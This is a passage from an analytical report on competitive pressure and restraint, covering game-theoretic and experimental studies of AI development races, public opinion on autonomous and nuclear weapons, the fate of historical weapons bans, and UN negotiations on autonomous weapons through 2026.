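- 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the growth both firms give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.2, profits grow at 0.1 instead of 0.2, so joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when the hazard is at least 0.1 per unit of time.

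This comparison shows which outcome the firms would rather share. Whether either firm would stick to that outcome is a separate matter, because each can change course alone. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions. With *α* at 0.4, *β* at 0.2 and *g* still at 0.5, they are:

| Hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| below 0.1 | racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | racing or pacing |
| above 0.2 | pacing only |

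The lower cutoff is again 0.1. Below it, joint racing is worth more to a firm than pacing, and a firm that abandons pacing can secure at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does.

The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, comes from the case where a rival will race no matter what. A firm level with that rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival's capability will determine how far the technology has passed the threshold. A firm slightly ahead can keep both safe for a while by advancing only as fast as the threshold until the rival catches up. But because the rival is not slowing down, the firm gives up growth at the full rate of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.2. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.2.

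Between the two cutoffs, the firms are again in an assurance game, where both would be better off pacing but neither wants to slow down while the other races. This region is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it grows with the harm each firm's progress does to the other. If *β* doubles to 0.4 and *α* rises to 0.6, the firms still prefer joint pacing once the hazard reaches 0.1, but racing can now persist up to a hazard of 0.3.

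Even firms willing to pace may race if they start too late. If the discount rate is 0.3, the hazard is 0.15 and both firms have already passed the threshold, they pause to let safety research catch up only if the wait is shorter than about one unit of time. Otherwise both race, since they would lose growth and remain in danger while they waited.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but the first firm keeps its lead and the higher profits it brings until disaster strikes. With the figures above and a hazard of 0.15, pacing can last if the delay is no longer than about 3.1 units of time. At a hazard of 0.11, just above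 the lower cutoff, the limit is about half a unit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models, because this would shorten the delay.

Quickly detecting whether a rival has stopped is not enough if neither side trusts the other to stop. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again, and that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. In this model, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low, while immediate stopping and a race to disaster are both possible if trust is moderate. Faster detection can even do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

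Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency because they concern different facts. Knowing that a rival is close behind can tempt a team to cut safety, while learning that a rival has slowed down can persuade a firm to slow down too. A report on a rival's unreleased models would reveal both how close the rival is and whether it has slowed down, and neither paper calculates the combined effect.

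The numbers in these models are illustrative, and nobody can measure the hazard of advanced AI well enough to say which region real companies are in. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

### A race of nine rounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a third model into a game for paid volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two players, each representing a company, choose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earns 1 unit in a round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who has gone furthest at the end wins a prize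 of 100, which the two split if they tie.

The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of this is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. If the maximum risk is 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who tie face the same risk, but the loser of a race does not.

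After the fifth round, and after each later one, the game ends with a probability of 20%, which makes nine rounds the average. In a game of exactly nine rounds, a player can expect to earn:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
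| Unsafe once against always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

The first row is half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 unit each. In the second row, the Unsafe player earns 21.6 over nine rounds and is certain to win the prize, for a total of 121.6. Multiplying this total by the chance of avoiding a setback (90%, 40% or 10%) gives the three figures. When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, always playing Unsafe against a careful rival seems to earn less than playing safe.

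But a player can win with just one Unsafe round, which puts it half a step ahead of a rival that always chooses Safe. The player then earns 10.4 from the rounds and 100 from the prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, the chance of a setback is only one ninth of that, or 10%, so the expected total is 99.4 instead of 59. The rival gets 8.6. Unconditional restraint therefore loses at all three levels of risk, even when the penalty for recklessness is high.

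The result changes if the rival starts with Safe and then copies the player's previous choice. If the player chooses Unsafe in the first round and Safe from then on, the rival chooses Unsafe in the second round and catches up. They split the prize, and at a maximum risk of 90% the player can expect a payoff of 54, less than the 59 from always choosing Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared this copying strategy, which starts with Safe, with three others: always Safe, always Unsafe, and starting with Unsafe and then copying. At a maximum risk of 90%, copying after a Safe start was the only equilibrium. At 10% and 60%, only the two strategies that start with Unsafe were stable.

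Copying has a weakness that their comparison leaves out. If a player waits until the fifth round to cheat, there is a one-in-five chance that the game will end before the rival can respond. At a maximum risk of 90%, cheating once at that point and then returning to Safe earns about 2 units more on average than never cheating. As with hidden capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cheater profits from the delay before the other side can react.

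### How volunteers played it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each pair played at one of the three levels of maximum risk. Before each round, players could see both sides' previous choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

The main comparison, registered in advance, was between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. The researchers expected more Safe choices at 90%, but people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. People's measured willingness to gamble did not predict who chose Unsafe.

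The researchers added the 10% risk group later, and its participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This rate is hard to compare with the other groups' rates because 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The differences between risk levels were not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics.

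The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as if the rival had chosen Safe. The researchers had not planned this analysis before collecting the data. In the regression they had planned, the effect was in the same direction but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). They acknowledge that the pattern does not prove that one move caused the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

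The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the tendency was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (*p* = 0.048 and 0.113).

The results give some support to the view that restraint depends on reciprocity. People seem to have matched what their rivals did, which makes a threat of retaliation credible. But most choices were Unsafe even at a maximum risk of 90%, where joint restraint would have left players much better off than joint recklessness, so the possibility of reciprocity did not produce much restraint.

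These results are harder to apply to governments and companies. The prize was worth £2. Each volunteer decided alone within two minutes, while a company has a board, lawyers and safety staff who may disagree. The players could not talk, sign an agreement or call in an inspector. Only a winner could suffer the setback, so a player could avoid all danger by staying slightly behind. Losing control of advanced AI would also harm the loser of the race and everyone else, which might make people more careful or might leave each of them hoping that someone else would be careful.

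The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that people with no unusual taste for risk will often take risks when the rules reward speed. A company's record of unsafe choices therefore need not mean that its leaders are naturally reckless. Replacing them with more cautious people might change little if the incentives stayed the same.

### Language models in the same race

Language models cost less than human participants, and a researcher can run them through thousands of races. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game and added races with three to five players. Both designers of the original experiment worked on the study.

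Pham and colleagues first tested whether the models understood the game by asking each one to recall the rules, work out the current state of a race, and calculate earnings and expected payoffs. Some models that recalled the rules well were still poor at tracking the race or calculating an expected payoff. Some also changed their choices when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or relabeled the two options, although neither change altered the game.

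This matters because a wrong move in one round changes every later round. A model that fails to track who is ahead may still choose Unsafe about as often as people do, so a researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that it behaved like a person. Pham and colleagues found that models with similar averages could respond quite differently to a rival's moves and to being behind. Adding players had no consistent effect across models, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that more competitors usually mean more danger.

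The researchers say their results apply only to those seven models with those instructions. The results can't replace evidence about officials or executives, but they are a reason to be cautious about any simulation in which language models play governments, because different wording could change who appears to favour restraint.

### Public support for autonomous weapons

Surveys can test whether a moral objection weakens when people hear that a rival has ignored it. In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a majority of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, and that people who were unsure leaned towards caution. Her findings supported the claim by campaigners for a ban that the public found such weapons repugnant.

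Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania then asked a version of her question in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), giving different groups different background information. He concluded that opposition depended on context, with people more willing to support the weapons if they heard that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. Horowitz said in a lecture, reported by The Colgate Maroon-News, that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that America's adversaries were already building and deploying the technology.

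Carpenter objected to the design of Horowitz's survey in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She pointed out that his questions prompted people to assume that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. People who accept those assumptions for the sake of a survey may not believe them in real life. Horowitz defended his approach in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), while crediting Carpenter's survey as his starting point.

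Her objection has less force against the question about rivals, because governments are developing such weapons and voters will hear about it. The answers to that question also bear on which game the public thinks it is in. In a prisoner's dilemma, people would want the weapon whether or not the enemy had it. Americans who oppose the weapon in general but accept it once adversaries have it have preferences closer to those of an assurance game. To confirm this, a survey would have to tell another group that adversaries had verifiably given up the weapon, and see whether support fell.

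Newer experiments have found that public support for autonomous weapons depends a good deal on accuracy. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of a large American sample, found that support depended significantly on whether people thought these weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support was highest in China, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed opinions in a similar way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

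Rosendorf and colleagues varied who the enemy was, not whether it had autonomous weapons, so their finding about enemies does not contradict Horowitz. Their findings about accuracy are a problem for campaigners who want to stigmatize the weapons. An objection based on mistakes will weaken as the technology improves, even if no rival ever builds such weapons, so campaigners would need people to object even to a machine that chooses its human targets correctly.

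None of these surveys measured what governments do. Respondents are not responsible for how a war turns out, and the public does not vote on which weapons defence ministries adopt. Public opinion can still make it politically harder or easier for a government to adopt a weapon. If Horowitz is right about the effect of rivals, officials who want autonomous weapons can make adoption easier by announcing that an adversary already has them, and secrecy makes that claim hard for voters to check.

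## What happened to earlier weapons bans under pressure

Weapons bans are a harder test than games with small prizes, because governments have had to keep or break them while fighting for survival. The Second World War is especially useful because it tested three limits at once. The limit on submarine attacks against merchant ships failed almost immediately, the limit on bombing cities gave way within a year, and the limit on poison gas held on the European battlefield. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro tried to explain the difference in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997).

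### Submarines, bombers and gas

The London Protocol of 1936 clearly barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Germany and more than 40 other states accepted it. But a submarine had to surface to obey the rule, and Lamberth and Scharre point out that even a lightly armed merchant ship was a danger to a surfaced submarine. On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. Its captain had disobeyed orders, but the German navy lifted most of its restrictions over the following months. Britain loosened its own rules in 1940. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

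The rule on bombing was much vaguer. A 1907 convention protected "undefended" towns, which meant little once almost every city had some anti-aircraft guns, and governments never ratified the more detailed rules that lawyers drafted in 1923. Some airmen argued that the threat to civilians would prevent wars or end them quickly. Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939, but Britain and Germany at first avoided each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre attribute Hitler's restraint to fear of retaliation, not to the law. After German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, Britain began raiding industry in the Ruhr. The raids on London and Berlin that August ended the remaining restraint, and by 1942 Britain was deliberately bombing residential districts.

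An earlier ban on gas failed. In 1899 governments agreed not to fire projectiles designed to spread it, but in April 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the wording technically allowed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed that loophole by prohibiting any use of gas in war, though it let states keep stocks. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared they would no longer be bound if another country broke it. In the Second World War both sides had large stocks, and neither used them on the battlefield in Europe. States still used gas against people who could not retaliate in kind. Japan used it against Chinese troops, and Nazi Germany murdered people with it on an enormous scale in its death camps.

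Legro judged a norm's strength by how precisely it told armies what to do, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. By those measures the submarine rule was strong and the bombing rule weak, yet the submarine rule failed first. He found that organisational culture, meaning each service's beliefs about how to fight a war, was a better predictor. The German navy expected to use submarines against trade and soon did. The British navy, which thought mainly in terms of battleships, kept the rule for longer. The Royal Air Force saw long-range bombing as its main purpose, whereas the German air force put more weight on supporting troops. Britain was the first of the two to start a bombing campaign against the other's industry. Gas had little place in either army's plans.

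This could also explain why accidents had different effects. When German crews hit central London by mistake, Britain, whose air force already believed in bombing cities, bombed Berlin the next night. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari. The gas killed dozens of people, but neither side started a gas war.

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and material interests, doubt that culture adds much. Michael Desch argued in 1998 that cultural theories were at best a supplement to realism, and that their supporters had not chosen cases in which the two approaches predict different results. That criticism fits much of the wartime record. Britain depended on imports, and submarines were Germany's best means of cutting off those imports. After France fell, bombers were almost the only means Britain had of attacking Germany.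 Each side dropped the rule that hindered it most, as a realist would expect without knowing anything about the two services' habits.

In Duffield, Farrell and colleagues' *Isms and Schisms* (1999), John Duffield replied that Desch was applying a double standard by requiring cultural theories, but not realism, to explain hard cases better than their rivals. Duffield also thought that cases which fit both theories still help show that a cultural explanation is plausible. That is true, but it leaves open which explanation is right about 1940.

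The American navy fits Legro's argument less well. Before the war it had trained its submarines mainly to fight warships, yet it dropped the rule on the first day. Joel Holwitt's history *"Execute against Japan"* (2009) shows that the navy's leaders had been preparing to do so before Pearl Harbor. Officers can evidently abandon a habit quickly if they see enough to gain. Legro's account of gas is also open to objection. If stigma discourages armies from training with a weapon, as Price and Tannenwald argue, then the armies' lack of interest in gas was partly an effect of the norm, and Legro has treated the two as competing explanations when they are parts of the same one.

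### Morrow's study of wars from 1899 to 1991

Three limits in one war are too few to show what usually happens. James Morrow, whom Lamberth and Scharre cite on unilateral restraint, collected data on every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War* describes his method. He divided each war into pairs of opponents, so that in the Second World War the United States and Japan form one pair and the United States and Germany another. He then rated how well each side obeyed the law towards the other on nine subjects, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians. With these ratings he could test whether a state's conduct varied with its opponent's conduct, its own form of government and the treaties each side had ratified.

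In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) argues that the laws of war have to be self-enforcing. No court can stop an army in the middle of a war, so the parties obey only when they think it is in their interest. A treaty helps by making public what each side has agreed to and what will count as a breach. The results in Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) fit this theory fairly well. Reciprocity was stronger when both opponents had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to obey it, while ratification made no difference to the conduct of other governments.

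That last result suggests that a treaty between a democracy and an autocracy works, if it does, mostly because each side can retaliate, rather than because each has signed. Lamberth and Scharre note that domestic institutions make democracies somewhat slower to abandon a treaty after the enemy has broken it, but this restraint seldom lasts.

Compliance also varied with how easily individuals could break a rule, according to Morrow's book *Order within anarchy*. A single soldier can shoot a prisoner, but a gas attack requires orders, stocks and trained units. Governments can therefore keep a promise about gas more reliably than one about prisoners, and an enemy has better reason to treat a gas attack as deliberate. The book also found that violations tend to come early in a war. If so, many states that broke the rules had probably decided to do so beforehand rather than being provoked into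 it.

The evidence for reciprocity is inconclusive. If both sides in a war behave badly, one may have copied the other, or the type of war may have led both to do so. Studies of past wars also disagree about the effect of treaties. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006) that states which had signed the laws of war were no less likely to kill civilians deliberately. Because of this disagreement, Chilton used a survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* to test whether the public presses a democracy to obey those laws. He found qualified support for the idea that it does when people expect the enemy to obey them too.

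### A treaty without inspectors

States can retaliate against a breach only if they notice it. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, make or keep such weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

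The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

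American officials thought they could give up biological weapons with little military loss, because the weapons were unreliable and the United States had nuclear ones. Soviet planners wanted them for a large war, and also seem to have assumed that the Americans were lying about giving theirs up. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed in a secret American programme until he toured the abandoned sites in 1991. Inspections could have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet cheating.

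Lamberth and Scharre count the biological weapons ban among the early ones that succeeded. It succeeded in that no government is known to have used these weapons on a battlefield since 1945, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them. It was also not especially early, because the United States already had an arsenal to destroy. Stigma led Soviet leaders to go to great trouble to hide their programme, but not to close it. Most proposed limits on advanced AI would likewise restrict what companies and governments do in secret on their own premises, so an agreement without inspections would restrain them about as little.

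### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers came early. By the mid-1990s several countries had lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The Pentagon had been developing its own and at first opposed a ban, but changed its policy in 1995. That October, a conference of CCW members adopted Protocol IV, which bans the use or transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

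The drafters defined the banned laser weapons by their purpose rather than their power or range. Lamberth and Scharre explain that this meant nobody had to predict how lasers would develop. Armies kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, and the protocol does not cover blinding that these devices cause as a side effect. It also doesn't prohibit research or production.

Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban a success, and no army has since routinely blinded its enemies with lasers. But the ban has never faced much pressure. Armies could already kill the soldiers they would have blinded, they could use dazzling lasers instead, and no government has lost a battle because it lacked blinding ones. The ban is close to the easy music in Downs and colleagues' orchestra example, because states gave up little by complying. The ICRC is right that states find it easier to give up a weapon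 before they depend on it, but the laser ban is poor evidence that they would give up one they badly wanted.

### How firm the nuclear taboo is

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no treaty that the nuclear powers have joined forbids it. *Nuclear Shibboleths* divides the usual explanations into fear of nuclear retaliation and moral constraint. The historical record rarely shows which explanation applies, because officials who feared retaliation could also have had moral objections. Researchers have therefore turned to survey experiments, many of which involve enemies without nuclear weapons.

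*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, reports the best-known early survey experiment on attitudes to using nuclear weapons. The researchers gave Americans a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria, and asked whether the United States should destroy it with nuclear or conventional missiles. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success. About half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%. Effectiveness should have mattered much less if people had thought of nuclear weapons as forbidden. Press and colleagues concluded that most of the aversion came from weighing the consequences.

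Sagan and Valentino then gave Americans a choice like President Truman's in 1945. In the survey scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the United States could end a war with Iran either by an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or by a nuclear strike on a city that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. More than half of respondents preferred the strike, and almost 60% would have approved of it. Approval was about as high when the strike would kill two million.

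Later experiments found that these opinions change easily. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found less support for saturation bombing of a city in the Iranian scenario when they reminded people of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear explosion made people less likely to prefer or approve of a nuclear strike. In a study of Americans and South Koreans, signs that an adversary was holding back made people less willing to use nuclear weapons, which resembles the reciprocity that Morrow found between armies. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a series of experiments that began in 2019 with variations on the Iranian scenario, concludes that there is no general human attitude to using these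 weapons and that much depends on the context and the person.

Voters do not order nuclear strikes, so Smetana and colleagues asked people closer to government. They surveyed 103 members of the British parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones, and asked them to imagine advising their president or prime minister. In one scenario Iran, despite a public warning of a nuclear response, had killed about 4,700 of the country's troops and 6,100 local civilians in an attack that included nerve agents. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported nuclear retaliation, and others that 81% opposed it. The share who said they would be likely to advise a nuclear strike was:

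| | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The difference among members of parliament narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because the sample was so small. When North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion had a smaller effect, which was clear only among British government employees. The taboo therefore gives leaders some protection against pressure to strike first, as long as voters share it, but it may do little once another country has struck.

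The survey participants were answering questions about fictional crises, and most had never been near a decision of this kind. Real leaders have been more cautious than the surveys suggest. American presidents accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using a nuclear weapon. But none of them faced a choice as stark as the one in the experiment, between a quick victory and 20,000 dead soldiers. The experiments are good evidence that the taboo is conditional, and the record since 1945 is good evidence that leaders would break it in far fewer circumstances than survey participants would.

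### The landmine treaty and Russia's neighbours

The negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty chose not to make it reciprocal. Its members promise never to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, even against an enemy that uses them. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but no member left for more than 25 years.

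Then Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines on a huge scale. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawing from the landmines treaty, citing military threats that had "significantly increased". Saulius Skvernelis, the speaker of Lithuania's parliament, justified withdrawal more bluntly by saying that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions", according to TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty due to Russian threats*. Finland soon made a similar decision, pointing to its worsening security.

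A withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention, which bans landmines, takes effect six months after the UN secretary-general receives notice. UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026) reported that Lithuania left on 27 December 2025 and Finland on 10 January 2026. Estonia and Latvia left on the same day as Lithuania, and Poland followed on 20 February 2026. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades* (2026).

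Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty during its war with Russia, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the withdrawing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful and says that Ukraine has since acquired, made and used new mines, including some delivered by drones.

The defence ministers of four of the departing states said that their countries would still protect civilians in war, and Estonia's minister added that his country had no plans to use the mines at that time. Poland now intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland expects to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*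 (Newdick, 2026) connects the Finnish decision with Russia's military build-up near NATO's northern flank.

Most members have stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. It still binds 162 states, about 85% of the world's total by the count in Handicap International's *Landminen-Monitor 2026* (2026). The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined while others were leaving. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, stressed that Lebanon joined "in the midst of conflict". Norway also borders Russia but has kept the treaty, so a border with Russia does not by itself explain the withdrawals.

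Still, the total is weak evidence of the treaty's strength, because most of the 162 members don't expect an invasion that mines might slow. Of the members that felt most threatened by Russia, five left and one broke the treaty. This is the strongest modern case for the first view, since democracies that had accepted a humanitarian norm openly gave it up when keeping it seemed dangerous. It also fits the second view, because the treaty did not restrain the army they feared. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that rules of war depend on mutual expectations even when the legal text denies it. The landmine treaty held for 25 years without such an expectation between Russia and its neighbours, but for most of that time few people in the neighbouring countries thought they would need mines.

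The withdrawals give less support to the third view, though they do not refute it. The five governments gave notice, argued their case in parliament and left by the legal route, as states do when they expect others to object. But two of the five, Finland and Poland, had joined the treaty in 2012, long after the stigma against the banned weapons had spread. If one side's habits and reputation were enough to outweigh military need, those two would likely have stayed.

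### What separates the rules that held

The table compares the cases on the four factors. The ratings are rough judgements. "Reciprocity" means that each side could hurt the other in response to a breach.

| Rule | Military value | Detectability | Reciprocity | Stigma | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning merchant ships, 1936 | High for Germany, and for the United States against Japan | High | Weak, because the attackers had less shipping to lose | Moderate | Failed within months |
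| Not bombing cities, 1939 | High for Britain after France fell | High | Strong | Moderate | Held between Britain and Germany until 1940 |
| No gas, 1925 | Low to moderate | High for use, low for stocks | Strong in Europe, absent in China | Strong | Held on the European battlefield |
| No biological weapons, 1972 | Low for the United States, high for Soviet planners | Low | Weak, because the breach was secret | Strong | Soviet Union armed secretly, with no known use in battle |
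| No blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | High for use, low for development | Moderate | Moderate | Held, with little pressure |
| No nuclear use since 1945 | High as a threat, lower in battle | High | Strong between nuclear powers only | Strong but conditional | Held |
| No anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Low for most members, high for Russia's neighbours | Moderate | None with Russia | Strong | Held for most, with five withdrawals and Ukraine's breach |

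A weapon's military value to a particular government at a particular moment best distinguishes the bans that held from those that collapsed. Under the same treaty, Poland gave up a good deal of military value and Tonga gave up none. The rules on submarines and bombers collapsed when those weapons became each side's main way of hurting the other. Gas and blinding lasers never became that important to anyone who could expect retaliation.

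Reciprocity also helps explain why gas was used in China but not on European battlefields, and why a clear and popular rule could not protect merchant ships when the attacker had little shipping of its own at risk. It did not preserve the limit on bombing cities. There, each side's ability to retaliate restrained the other at first but later drove the escalation.

Being able to detect a breach mattered mainly because it let other states respond in kind. Everyone could see ships sinking and cities burning, but that did not stop a government that had decided an attack was worth the retaliation. When a breach was hidden, as with Soviet biological weapons, the threat of retaliation had no effect.

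Of the four factors, stigma is the poorest guide to whether a rule held. It was strong for gas, germs, nuclear weapons and mines, but the rules on each fared differently. Stigma seems to have affected how governments broke or left a rule more than whether they did, although nuclear non-use against enemies without such weapons is hard to explain otherwise. Seven cases are too few to settle the relative weight of four factors, particularly when people judge military value partly by what armies later did. They do suggest that the governments most likely to leave a ban on autonomous weapons would be those that expect a stronger neighbour to attack and see cheap drones as the best way of stopping it, however many distant states had signed.

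## Negotiations on military AI and autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2013. By December 2026 they had agreed on a definition and a set of draft elements, but not on any new binding rule. The UN General Assembly has also voted on the subject every year since 2023, and smaller groups of states have signed voluntary declarations on military AI in general.

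### From informal talks to a drafting mandate

Experts first met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal expert group took over in 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the group's 2018 talks, 26 of the 88 participating countries wanted a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but others, including Russia, the United States, Japan and Israel, did not, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018). Russia was willing to accept a milder French and German proposal for a political declaration on the human role in using these weapons, but that failed too.

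The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. One of them, which Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* quotes, is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Each army could decide what that required.

By the time of the CCW's review conference in December 2021, forty countries wanted new law on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking it. The United States instead proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but few delegations were interested. The conference agreed only that the experts would "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures during ten days of meetings.

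In 2023 CCW members gave the group its first three-year mandate, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because this wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could work on the same draft.

### The text of September 2026

The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026, though delegates had stopped the clock and finished in the early hours of Saturday. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a few days later in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure their use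 is lawful, restricts systems that cannot comply with the law, and lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The draft of December 2025, reproduced in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon fairly broadly, as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the revised version on the last day. Whether a system counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. If soldiers send a drone to attack any tank it finds in an area, it counts because it selects the target. It may not count if they send it against a particular formation they have identified themselves.

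In September, states protected their armies mostly by cutting paragraphs other than the definition, which Tsagas had expected them to narrow. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that in den Bosch deleted one whole paragraph on the Thursday. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. The Swiss delegate called the remaining text a minimum and warned against further cuts.

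American and Russian delegates then spent about 15 hours amending the text further, and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Human Rights Watch adds that the final version dropped references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August, ICRC (2026) had asked states to keep those last four requirements because they put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

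Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation. Its delegate said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. She added that the group's work should never become the basis for a binding treaty.

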